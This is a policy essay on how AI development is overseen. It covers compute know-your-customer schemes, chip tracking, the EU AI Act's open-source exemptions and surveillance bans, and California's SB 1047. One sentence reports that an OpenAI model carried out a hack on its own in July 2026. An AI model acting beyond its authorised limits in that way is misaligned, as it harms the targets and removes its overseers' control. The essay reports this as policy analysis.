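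Howard would regulate uses instead. People who misuse a model would be liable, companies would have to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and governments would secure targets such as chemical laboratories. He argues that "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity" because a model does nothing until someone uses it. This is the weakest step in the essay, because Howard himself predicts that criminals will steal models from the companies that develop them, and *Frontier AI Regulation* gave theft before release as one reason to license development. He also concludes too quickly that controls are pointless if some people can evade them. A rule that delayed most would-be developers by two years could be worth having even if a few got round it.

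In the week before Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* (2023) appeared that autumn, President Biden issued an executive order on AI and the British government held an AI Safety Summit. The Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness, which Mozilla led that October, was much milder than Howard's essay. It acknowledges that people can abuse both open and proprietary models, and calls it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that tight proprietary control is the only protection from society-wide harm. It warns that rushing into the wrong regulation can concentrate power. It does not mention surveillance, and it even asks for help for regulators to "monitor large scale AI systems".

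That moderation helps explain the range of signatories. Besides the companies and digital-rights groups already named, they included the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa, the security expert Bruce Schneier, Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales, Brett Solomon of the digital-rights group Access Now, and serving ministers from France and Taiwan. The signatories acknowledged disagreeing about how developers should manage and release open models. In a joint letter with CDT the following March, Mozilla (2024) asked the White House and Congress to "exercise great caution" before regulating the publication of open models.

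### What each kind of monitoring would collect

Few companies own enough chips to train a frontier model, so many rent them. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes requiring the companies that rent out chips to check large customers, much as banks do. The check would apply to anyone approaching the amount of computing that trained GPT-4, a run that Egan and Heim estimate at $50 million. The provider would collect the customer's company registration details and the names of its directors, along with the dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government ID numbers of key staff and owners. It would ask what the computing was for and track how much the customer used, but would not look at the customer's code or data. It would also report customers who matched a government list of warning signs, such as close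 ties to a country of concern.

The US government's own proposal went wider. The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposed rule, reproduced by Justia (2024), drew on an order to verify the identity of foreign persons who open or keep cloud accounts, however little computing they use. Providers would have had to ask every customer for some information to tell which were foreign, so Americans would have lost some anonymity too. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as unfinished in March 2025. Two months later the department said it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era export control. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* concluded that this would leave no US export control restricting cloud computing.

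Lawmakers have since concentrated on China. The Cloud Security Act, which two members of the House introduced in June 2026, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Each company would decide whose activity looks suspicious. A bill on remote access to restricted technology had passed the House by November, according to International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026). The administration was also drafting its own rule, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access*.

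Some plans go much further. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "pause button" for AI. Critics can object to this plan without exaggerating it, because cloud providers would have to keep a record of how each identified customer used their computers, and refuse large amounts of computing to anyone they had not verified.

President Biden's executive order required developers to notify the government when they trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, and to share their security measures and safety test results. These reports covered companies and their models, not users. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The proposed cloud rule would have required providers to tell the government when a foreign person used their services to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

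The Chip Security Act, a bill against smuggling AI chips to China, would collect the chips' locations. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that officials could choose between inspections of the buyer's premises, written assurances from companies, and signals from the chip itself. The industry's trade association called the requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia staff had told him privately that they could meet them. The committee text quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) covers chips that go to foreign countries or change hands there. It does not cover a chip that stays in an American data centre or home computer, though a manufacturer might find it easier to build the same mechanism into every chip.

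The act was one of three chip bills that lawmakers wanted to attach to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), he was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. Congress still had to vote on the final package.

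A company that runs a model on its own servers can scan what its customers type and what the model answers. This covers every user, including people who ask about their health or their marriage. As in Bostrom's panopticon, software flags suspicious material, which staff may then review. SB 53 does not require companies to scan prompts, but its duty to report incidents encourages them to. Egan and Heim's scheme does not cover running models, though they mention overseeing it as a possible tool for later. Scanning misses anyone who runs a downloaded model at home, so a government that relied on it would have a reason to restrict open weights.

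### The replies

Supporters answer that a compute threshold exempts almost everyone. Egan and Heim expected theirs to cover only "a handful of models" when they wrote, from customers who could easily afford the paperwork. A student renting a few chips would never reach it. This is a good answer to the claim that any oversight of AI development must extend to personal computers, but it doesn't apply to the Commerce Department's identity rule, which had no such threshold for opening an account.

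A second answer, from Egan and Heim, is that cloud companies already have enough information to enforce a threshold without reading anyone's data. The companies bill by the hour for each chip, so they know how much computing a customer buys, and the type of chips and how they are connected give clues to whether the customer is training a model. Egan and Heim admit that verifying what the computing is for is much harder, and that a customer could split a project between several providers. The providers would then have to share information about their customers.

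Such a scheme might grow as bank reporting rules did. American banks had to report transactions above $10,000, customers split their payments to stay under the limit, and lawmakers made the splitting a crime. By 2022 American financial institutions were spending about $40 billion a year on compliance with rules against financial crime. Egan and Heim cite this history to show that customer checks can work and what they need to work well, but it also supports the critics, who expect each evasion to justify more monitoring. The scheme could also become a form of licensing, since Egan and Heim suggest that the same checks could later confirm that a customer follows safety standards before it gets any computing.

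Supporters can also reply with Bostrom's argument about timing. If governments adopt only weak rules while things are calm, a disaster may lead to emergency powers that nobody has had time to limit. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that in July 2026, after an OpenAI model carried out a hack on its own, House members unveiled a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models. This fits the prediction, since SB 53, a fairly light law, was already in force. But it is only one case, and it doesn't show that stricter early rules would have prevented the bill. A legislature that already had a monitoring system might respond to a frightening incident by expanding it. A better argument for early rules is that lawmakers have time to debate and include warrant requirements, deletion dates and independent oversight.

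### If chips and algorithms keep getting cheaper

A compute threshold spares ordinary people only while dangerous models are expensive to train. Suppose, for illustration, that training a model with a dangerous capability costs $50 million today, that better algorithms halve the number of operations needed each year, and that the price per operation halves every two years. After six years, the training run would need a sixty-fourth of the operations at an eighth of the price per operation, and would cost about $98,000. After ten years, it would cost about $1,500.

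A regulator who leaves the threshold unchanged will miss the training runs that matter, but lowering it will bring in universities and start-ups, and eventually hobbyists, as the critics predicted. Egan and Heim foresee part of this problem. They say that more efficient algorithms may require a lower threshold, but also that it could rise if society gets better at coping with AI. *Frontier AI Regulation* similarly argues that a capability becomes less dangerous as defences improve, and that the most advanced models can help build those defences. On this view, the threshold can change over time as long as it follows the frontier and gives defenders a head start.

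That is a reasonable defence of a temporary measure, but the head start may be short, because open-weight models follow closely behind the best closed ones. Monitoring large training runs would also miss anyone who fine-tunes published weights. To keep a capability scarce for longer, a government would have to control who publishes weights, which would again require the licence and raise the same constitutional problems.

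Howard's scenario of gamers training a frontier model together is less convincing for now. He conceded that it would be hard to organise, and the chips in a training run must constantly exchange results, which is slow over home internet connections. A leading model still needs huge clusters of specialised chips, which a government can find without searching anyone's home. The critics' argument therefore doesn't hold against a rule that covers only the largest current training runs, though it does hold against any plan to keep a given capability from everyone permanently, because the number of people to watch grows each year.

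If controls on computing weaken, governments can still guard the other things an attacker needs. Bostrom and Howard both recommend this for biology. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies should make synthetic DNA to order, and that biotech suppliers should check their customers more carefully. Howard rejects monitoring of computers but would accept securing every benchtop DNA printer, because that is a much smaller and less invasive task than "restricting all the world's computing devices". Someone with a model's instructions for making a pathogen would still have to get past the supplier. Using a model to break into computer networks requires no such supplies, so protection against that would depend on better software security.

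## 2021 to 2026: Open-source and digital-rights campaigns on the EU AI Act

The European Union had already been writing a general law on AI for two years when American senators were discussing AI licences in 2023. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The elected Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each wanted changes. The three institutions agreed on a text in December 2023, after closed negotiations known as trilogues. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages.

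Two campaigns tried to change the AI Act. Open-source developers wanted to keep publishing models without taking on duties meant for large companies, while EDRi and its allies wanted to ban several kinds of police and border surveillance. The campaigners were divided over the duties of model developers, and some of Europe's main digital-rights groups sided with AI safety groups.

### How general-purpose models came into the law

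The Commission's draft regulated uses of AI. It banned a few practices and put heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or help the police assess suspects. Someone who published a model had no duties unless it became part of a high-risk system. This suited open-source projects and was close to what Jeremy Howard later recommended, but it also meant that the law largely did not cover developers of general-purpose models.

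In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, EDRi, Access Now and six other rights groups objected to this gap in a letter to Parliament, *Call for better protections of people affected at the source*. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, and The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, also signed it. The signatories argued that a fault in a general-purpose model would spread to the hundreds of applications built on it, and that the customers who built them could neither see nor change the original design. They wanted the developer to meet all the requirements for high-risk systems, "regardless of the means by which these systems are later made available". The letter's examples included BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion, both of which anyone could download.

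The letter's examples of harm were extremist text, encouragement of self-harm, anti-Muslim bias and leaks of personal data. It did not mention mass casualties or loss of control, so the rights groups could support duties on developers without accepting the safety groups' view of catastrophic risk.

Some people in the open-source world agreed with them. Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk* describes a policy brief, written by researchers from Mozilla and Hugging Face among others, that argued against exempting the original developers. In *How the EU can take on general purpose AI*, Mozilla separately asked legislators to divide the duties between those who develop a model and those who adapt it, and to account for "the special nature of open source".

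In December 2022, the Council added general-purpose AI, including open-source releases, to its version of the Act. Parliament went further in June 2023 with an article on "foundation models", its name for models that people can adapt to many tasks. The article would have required developers of these models to reduce foreseeable risks, check their training data, set up a quality management system, register the model and keep its technical documentation for ten years. Parliament exempted free and open-source components from most of the Act, but not foundation models.

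### What open-source developers asked for

EleutherAI, Hugging Face, GitHub, Creative Commons, Open Future and LAION, a non-profit that publishes large training datasets, replied in July 2023 with *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. They made five requests:

1. Define an "AI component", so that developers know which parts of a system the law covers.
2. State that developing open-source components together, or posting them in a public repository, does not make someone subject to the Act.
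3. Set up an AI Office that works with open-source developers.
4. Let researchers test systems in limited real-world conditions, including public demonstrations.
5. Fit the duties on foundation models to how people develop and use them.

The paper's objections to Parliament's text were mostly practical. A quality management system is meant for organisations with a finished product and staff who know the law, and volunteer projects often have neither. These projects usually run on borrowed computers, so only the owner of the machines can measure the energy used. They may also have nobody to keep documents for ten years. EleutherAI itself, for example, spent nearly three years as a group of volunteers without a legal entity. Requiring independent experts might mean hiring auditors, although outsiders can already examine an open model more easily than a closed one.

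These are good reasons to spare volunteers, but they don't apply to Meta, which has lawyers and its own data centres. EleutherAI and its partners partly accepted this and proposed two tiers of duties. Basic duties on transparency, training data, technical documentation and risk assessment would apply to every foundation model placed on the market or put into service. Heavier duties would apply to models that companies deployed commercially or that passed a threshold, which the AI Office would set and review.

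In *The AI Act should promote grassroots innovation in open models*, Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, proposed narrowing the foundation-model article to cover only models meant for high-risk systems. Anyone building such a system would have to choose a compliant model and get the documentation from its developer. Sharing a model freely would not count as placing it on the market unless the sharing was part of a commercial activity. Regulators could judge a developer's intentions from its contracts, public statements and financial interest in the release.

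This would have protected a student who posts a fine-tuned model but left a large gap, because "high-risk" in the Act refers to uses such as hiring and policing. A company could publish a model that was very good at breaking into computers, say it was for research, and have to make only its "best efforts" to follow some general principles. Brakel and Uuk (2023), in *FLI Position Paper*, argued the opposite, that general-purpose systems need regulation whether or not anyone later puts them to a high-risk use.

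### The campaign against state surveillance

EDRi's campaign began well before the argument over foundation models. In November 2021 it coordinated an open letter from 114 organisations, Computer Weekly reported. They asked for a ban on remote biometric identification, the use of faces or other bodily features to recognise people at a distance, that would bind companies as well as the police. Statewatch, which monitors civil liberties in Europe, had just revealed that interior ministries wanted to let private companies run such systems for police forces. In March 2022, EDRi and the criminal-justice group Fair Trials called for a ban on systems that predict crime, in a statement that Statewatch published.

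In July 2023, EDRi, Amnesty International and eleven other groups drafted *EU Trilogues*, a statement with 150 listed signatories. The signatories called for bans on predictive policing, emotion recognition and AI that assesses the risk posed by individual migrants. They also rejected the Council's proposal to exempt AI used for national security.

The campaigners preferred bans to safeguards because a camera searching for one suspect has to scan everyone who walks past. They also thought a partial ban could be worse than none, since governments would take a list of permitted uses as approval. According to EDRi's *The future of our fight against biometric mass surveillance*, no EU country had explicitly allowed live facial recognition in public before the Act. Governments wanted to keep it available for cases such as abductions and terrorist threats.

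Parliament adopted much of the campaign's programme, but national governments removed much of that in the trilogue. In November 2023, a month before the deal was reached, Amnesty International (2023) warned the Council that partial bans were "likely to legitimise rather than limit" some of the worst practices.

| Issue | The campaign's demand | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
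| Live facial recognition in public | Ban for everyone | Ban for everyone | Police may use it for listed purposes, such as finding abducted people or suspects in serious crimes |
| Facial recognition on recorded footage | Ban | Ban, except for serious crimes with a judge's approval | Allowed as a high-risk use |
| Predictive policing | Ban, for places as well as people | Ban, for places as well as people | Ban only on predictions about a person that rest solely on profiling or personality traits |
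| Emotion recognition | Full ban | Ban at work, in education, in policing and at borders | Ban at work and in education |
| National security | No blanket exemption | No blanket exemption | Exempt if that is the system's only purpose |

Access Now's *What's not in the EU AI Act deal* blames pressure from member states for the loss of the ban on emotion recognition in policing and migration. Ella Jakubowska of EDRi, quoted in Truthout's *EU's AI Act Falls Short*, called the overall package on biometric surveillance and profiling "at best lukewarm".

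The campaign won some new rights and duties, which EDRi, Amnesty International and their partners listed in *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024). Many organisations must assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. Public authorities must register their use of such systems, and the systems must be accessible to people with disabilities. People can complain to a regulator and ask for an explanation of some decisions.

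Most of these gains are weaker than they look. An organisation must list the risks to people's rights, but the Act does not explicitly require it to prevent them or to consult anyone affected. Police and migration authorities register their systems in a non-public part of the database. The bans do little to restrict AI in migration control, the high-risk list leaves out some tools that forecast and block people's movements, and AI in the EU's large migration databases need not comply until 2030. European companies may still export systems that the Act bans in the EU.

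Amnesty International and its partners also objected to the national-security exemption, which covers private suppliers as well as state agencies. A government could introduce mass facial recognition, call it national security and avoid every safeguard in the Act. The groups accepted that security can justify exceptions, but wanted authorities to make the case for each one. In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over a similar question about AI for state surveillance.

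### Where AI safety groups stood

Brakel and Uuk, writing for the AI safety group FLI during the trilogue, wanted the definition of general-purpose AI to cover systems released "as open-source software". They also wanted accredited outside auditors to certify each system before its developer could deploy it, a requirement close to licensing.

They also proposed a know-your-customer rule. A developer would record what its business customers planned to do with a model, check regularly that they were keeping to those plans, and restrict or withdraw access if it found a risk. FLI said the checks should be "necessary and proportionate" and would probably reach only a select number of customers. Even so, an open-weight developer could not obey such a rule, because it cannot withdraw access to weights that customers have already downloaded. The final Act included neither the customer checks nor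 the compulsory certificate.

In its paper, FLI did not ask for any bans on surveillance. It mentioned live biometric identification only as an example of a technology that outside assessors would check, while EDRi wanted it banned in public spaces. Neither FLI nor The Future Society signed the July 2023 statement. That doesn't show that they opposed the bans, but they seem to have left the campaign for them to others. The rights groups, by contrast, used the same statement to ask for clear duties on general-purpose AI. On this evidence, the digital-rights side gave the safety side more help than it received.

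FLI and the rights groups were both concerned about self-assessment. A late change to the text would let a company decide that its own system was not risky enough to count as high-risk. FLI saw a potential conflict of interest, and the rights groups feared that large companies would under-classify their products. The final Act kept the change but requires companies that use it to record their reasons.

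### What the exemptions cover

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy pushed to replace binding rules on foundation models with codes of conduct. The December deal kept binding rules but divided general-purpose models into two tiers, much as the open-source coalition had suggested.

Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Article 53(2) lifts the first two duties for models under a free and open-source licence. The licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer must publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. Foreign developers of such models also do not have to appoint a representative in the EU.

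The copyright policy and the training-data summary remain compulsory because published weights don't show what data a model was trained on. Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, a developer does not qualify for the exemption if its licence forbids commercial use or requires very large companies to ask for separate permission, as Meta's Llama licence does. Charging for the model also ends the exemption.

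Article 2(12) exempts free and open-source AI systems, meaning working applications and not just the models inside them, from the Act. The exemption doesn't apply to systems that are high-risk, banned, or required to disclose that they use AI, such as chatbots and deepfake generators. The law firm Orrick's guide *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls the exemption "surprisingly limited". For example, the Act still covers a volunteer who publishes a free tool for ranking job applicants.

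None of the model exemptions apply to a model with systemic risk. Under the Act, this is a model that matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models and could cause serious harm across the EU through its reach or its effects on health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer can contest this, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold.

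Besides the basic duties, the developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, including with simulated attacks, and assess and reduce the risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. According to Recital 104, in the Act's explanatory preamble, an open licence is not enough to excuse a developer from these duties when harm could spread at scale. This reasoning is sound for deliberate misuse, because letting everyone inspect a model does not stop someone from using it in an attack. It is less convincing for hidden flaws and biases, which outsiders may well find sooner in an open model.

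### Three releases compared

A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training data. Suppose a French laboratory publishes Model A, with 70 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, and a larger company publishes Model B, with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. Both use a licence that qualifies. A hospital then fine-tunes Model B on a billion tokens of medical notes and posts the result.

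| Release | Training operations | Duties under the rules on models |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4.2 × 10^24 | Copyright policy and training-data summary |
| Model B | 3.6 × 10^25 | All the basic duties, plus testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security |
| Hospital's version of B | 2.4 × 10^21 for the fine-tuning | None |

The hospital has no duties under these rules because the 2025 guidelines generally count someone who modifies a model as its new developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original. For Model B, a third is 1.2 × 10^25 operations, about 5,000 times what the hospital used. The hospital might still face the separate duties on high-risk systems if it turned its version into a system for diagnosing patients.

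Nearly all open-source developers are in the same position as the hospital or the developer of Model A. Model A's developer has even fewer obligations than the coalition had offered to accept, since the coalition's proposed basic tier included technical documentation and risk assessment. The coalition lost on one point, because uploading a model for anyone to download can count as placing it on the market. Hugging Face's *Open Source Developers Guide to the EU AI Act* says that many of the required practices are already common in open source.

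A safety group would worry that the Act treats someone who removes Model B's refusals the same as the hospital, because both use very little computing. The Act leaves it to Model B's developer to foresee this before publishing the model. As training becomes more efficient, the Commission will also have to lower the 10^25 threshold or designate smaller models one by one.

### The Code of Practice

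The Act says what developers must achieve but gives little detail on how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts and published by the Commission in July 2025, supplies that detail. It is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the copyright chapter applies to the developer of an open-source model without systemic risk, while all three apply to the developer of a model that the Act classifies as posing systemic risk.

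Under the safety chapter, developers may publish weights, but they are expected to decide in advance how much risk they will accept and to use safeguards that withstand attacks such as hostile fine-tuning, taking account of how they release the model. Such safeguards are difficult for open-weight developers to provide, because users can switch off any protection outside the weights. The security commitment, which covers theft, is more lenient. It ends when a developer publishes the weights, and it does not apply to a model less capable than one already available for download. This is marginal-risk reasoning, since stealing a model brings little benefit when a better one is free.

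Among the main open-weight developers, Mistral signed the code and Meta refused. EDRi's *One year of the AI Act* reported criticism from civil society and members of Parliament that industry had too much influence over the drafting. Two campaign groups complained to the EU's ombudsperson that consultancies the Commission had hired to help with AI rules had a commercial interest in the AI market.

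### Enforcement and the digital omnibus

The bans took effect in February 2025 and faced their first serious test in March, when Hungary changed its law to permit live facial recognition at protests, such as Budapest Pride, and for minor offences. EDRi argued that this broke the Act and complained that the EU did not step in. The case supports both sides of the argument about partial bans, because the Act gave opponents a specific EU rule to cite against Hungary, but citing it had not stopped the government. EDRi fared better on national security, where the Commission's guidelines on the bans made it harder for governments to claim the exemption on vague grounds.

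EDRi and a broad coalition also asked the EU not to reopen or delay the Act, but in July 2026 the EU adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation postponed the main duties on high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU said that technical standards and national regulators were not ready. The postponed duties include the fundamental-rights assessments that EDRi had won.

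The omnibus left in place the rules on general-purpose models, including the open-source exemption and the systemic-risk tier. As a result, the part of the Act that AI safety groups cared about most took effect on time, while much of what the digital-rights groups had won did not.

The same regulation added a ban that matters to open-source developers, covering AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Developers break the ban if they offer a system for that purpose, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material "without requiring significant technical modification" and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. A free image generator whose filter a user can remove by deleting one line of code looks at risk of breaking the ban, while one that a user must retrain is probably safer. The preamble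 to the omnibus also says that the duty to correct misuse after release should take account of open-source releases, which developers can't update remotely.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and order a developer to reduce a risk or take the model off the market. Fines go up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. An order to withdraw an open-weight model would not affect copies people had already downloaded.

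The omnibus also gave the Commission's AI Office more power over applications, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The office can inspect premises, order access to a system and impose daily penalties. National authorities still supervise police facial recognition, although Hungary's national law allowed the use EDRi objected to.

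## 2024: The fight over California's SB 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered much the same class of models as the EU's AI Act. Two of the bill's three sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice (now Encode). The third, Economic Security California Action, was mainly worried that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled the market for AI. The legislature passed the bill in August, the month the AI Act came into force, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

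Wiener amended the bill heavily before it reached Newsom, removing several of its most notorious provisions, such as the threat of a perjury charge. People on both sides kept arguing about outdated drafts.

### What the final bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to any "covered model", meaning one whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. From 2027, a state agency could change the operations threshold but not the dollar threshold, which would rise only with inflation.

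The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from serious crimes that a model committed with little human supervision, as well as other harms of comparable severity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

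Before training a covered model, the developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for dangers, including those that might appear after someone modified the model. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The developer could not release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

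The bill required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, send the attorney general an annual statement of compliance, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It did not require them to get an official's approval before a release, so it raised the problem of prior restraint less directly than a licensing scheme would.

Employees could report violations to the attorney general or the state's Labor Commissioner without retaliation. They could also report an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their employer had broken no law. These protections also covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on such risks.

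The attorney general could sue for damages or ask a court to order a developer to stop. Fines could reach 10 per cent for a first violation, and 30 per cent for later ones, of the cost of the computing used to train the model, but only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The bill also included a know-your-customer rule for cloud companies and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

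### How the bill changed

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the bill as it stood in March, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the June version.

| Subject | March | June | Final bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Same as June |
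| Main standard | Rule out hazardous capabilities, or add safeguards | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| Knowingly false certification | Perjury | Perjury | No new criminal liability |
| Shutdown | All copies and derivatives | The model, plus derivatives the developer controls | Only what the developer controls |
| Oversight | New Frontier Model Division | The division, under a new five-member board | Existing state agency, with a nine-member board |
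| Outside audits | As appropriate | From 2028 | Every year from 2026 |
| Safety protocol | Goes to the division | Goes to the division | Public, with redactions |

The March version of the bill relied on a "positive safety determination", a developer's finding that it could reasonably exclude the possibility of a hazardous capability. A coalition of business groups called this a catch-22, because a developer would have to prove a model was safe before training it to find out. The Senate committee replied that the coalition had misread the bill, since a developer that couldn't make the finding could still train the model if it adopted safeguards. The committee expected most developers to do this. R Street's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, from think tanks and others, similarly complained that developers would have to guarantee that nobody could misuse their models. The June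 amendments removed the determination.

Most of the later changes weakened the bill, but the rules on audits and publication became stricter. Two founders of a group that campaigns for AI transparency still thought lobbyists had turned "a watchdog into a lapdog". Eleveld and Jaisimha (2024) complained in *California SB 1047* that the attorney general could now sue only after a model had caused harm. This overstated the change, because the final text also allowed fines for an imminent threat and let the attorney general ask a court to intervene.

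### EFF's position

EFF (2024) took the position "support if amended" in a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 26 March. It asked the legislature to amend the bill "to focus on the creation of CalCompute", which would have removed or sidelined the safety duties that were the bill's main purpose. EFF did agree that developers should routinely assess the risks of their systems.

The Senate committee's analysis for its hearing a week later did not list EFF as a supporter or an opponent. No later EFF letter on the bill is known, so there is no evidence that EFF came to oppose the bill outright or that the amendments satisfied it.

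EFF objected in its letter that the bill was vague, punished wrong predictions, invaded privacy and drew attention away from the harm AI was already doing. It also expected that only the richest companies would be able to work out how to comply. It did not make a free-speech argument, although its lawyers had made that argument famous in the encryption cases. Chamber of Progress, an industry lobby, did make one in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, which called the bill "questionably constitutional" and relied on the protection that courts give to programming languages.

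The privacy objection concerned the know-your-customer rule, which would have required cloud companies to record each customer's identity, contact details, means of payment and IP addresses. Companies would have had to keep these records for seven years and give them to the attorney general on request. EFF also worried that officials could demand the shutdown of models that people were using lawfully.

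The final bill kept the customer checks. They applied only when a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, so they would have reached far fewer people than the Commerce Department's proposed identity rule. The final text also let a cloud company ask a corporate customer for business contact details instead of an individual's. But it did not require the attorney general to get a warrant for the records, a safeguard the sponsors could have added while giving up little.

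### Vague terms and the threat of prison

Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to Wiener on 8 August, a week before the last major amendments. They praised CalCompute and described themselves as strong proponents of effective AI regulation, but said the bill's fundamental structure needed significant changes to avoid harming open-source developers.

One of their complaints was that the bill required "reasonable assurance" of safety but explained only that this did not mean full or practical certainty. EFF had asked in March what counted as "unsafe behavior", and who would decide which threats were as severe as the ones the bill listed. The Senate committee also thought some of the language was "arguably overly vague".

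Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund explained the sponsors' response in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The amended bill would require "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law, and it listed factors for a court to consider, such as whether a developer's protocol was worse than its competitors'. This was an improvement, because courts have long experience of deciding whether someone was careless. But no court had applied the standard to a frontier model, so the first developers would still have had to guess what it required.

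The amendments did less to address EFF's complaints. The bill kept the clause on harms of "comparable severity". In its definition of a safety incident, the final version replaced "unsafe behavior" with any autonomous behaviour that a user had not requested and that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

The perjury clause caused the most alarm. Until August, the bill required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, which in California carries up to four years in prison. EFF objected to criminal penalties for "failing to predict the future correctly". According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, the start-up investor Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. This was wrong, because perjury requires knowingly making a false statement, so an honest mistake would not have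 qualified.

The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made a better argument, predicting that lawyers would tell executives to protect themselves by listing every imaginable risk, which would make the certificates less informative. In August, Wiener replaced the sworn certificate with an ordinary statement of compliance. EFF had asked for something like this in March, but some of the richest investors in Silicon Valley had also asked for it by August, so it's hard to say whose objection led to the change.

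### Shutting down copies that others hold

The March bill required a developer to be able to stop every copy and derivative of its model on every computer. No open-weight developer could do this without building a remote switch into the model's files, and anyone with the files could try to remove the switch. Andreessen Horowitz compared such a switch to an encryption backdoor because hackers could exploit either one.

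Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, raised the same objection in a letter on 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She argued that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could turn off at any time. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) replied that the shutdown duty ended once the model left the developer's possession, for example when the developer published the weights. The Assembly committee had said in June that open-source developers could "rest easy".

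The wording was less clear than Wiener claimed. The June text limited the shutdown duty to derivatives "controlled by a developer", but did not apply that limit to the covered model itself. Andreessen Horowitz concluded that the duty extended to models outside the developer's control. Wiener could answer that the bill counted even an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a downloaded copy was already exempt. The final text applied the limit to both covered models and derivatives, which settled the matter in the open-source developers' favour.

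### The new agency and the threshold

Mozilla and its partners also feared the power of the proposed Frontier Model Division, which could decide from 2027 how much computing would bring a model under the law. They expected universities and start-ups to pass the threshold of 10^26 operations soon. They wanted the law to require the division to update the threshold regularly, in consultation with the open-source community, and to relax it as models proved safe.

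In August, Wiener removed the division and gave its three main tasks to the existing Government Operations Agency. A Board of Frontier Models had to approve the agency's rules, and one of the board's nine members had to come from the open-source community. The June version already had both a division and a board, so *The endgame of California’s anti-AI*, a hostile commentary, was wrong to argue that the division had merely changed its name. But the critics were right that state officials would still set the threshold.

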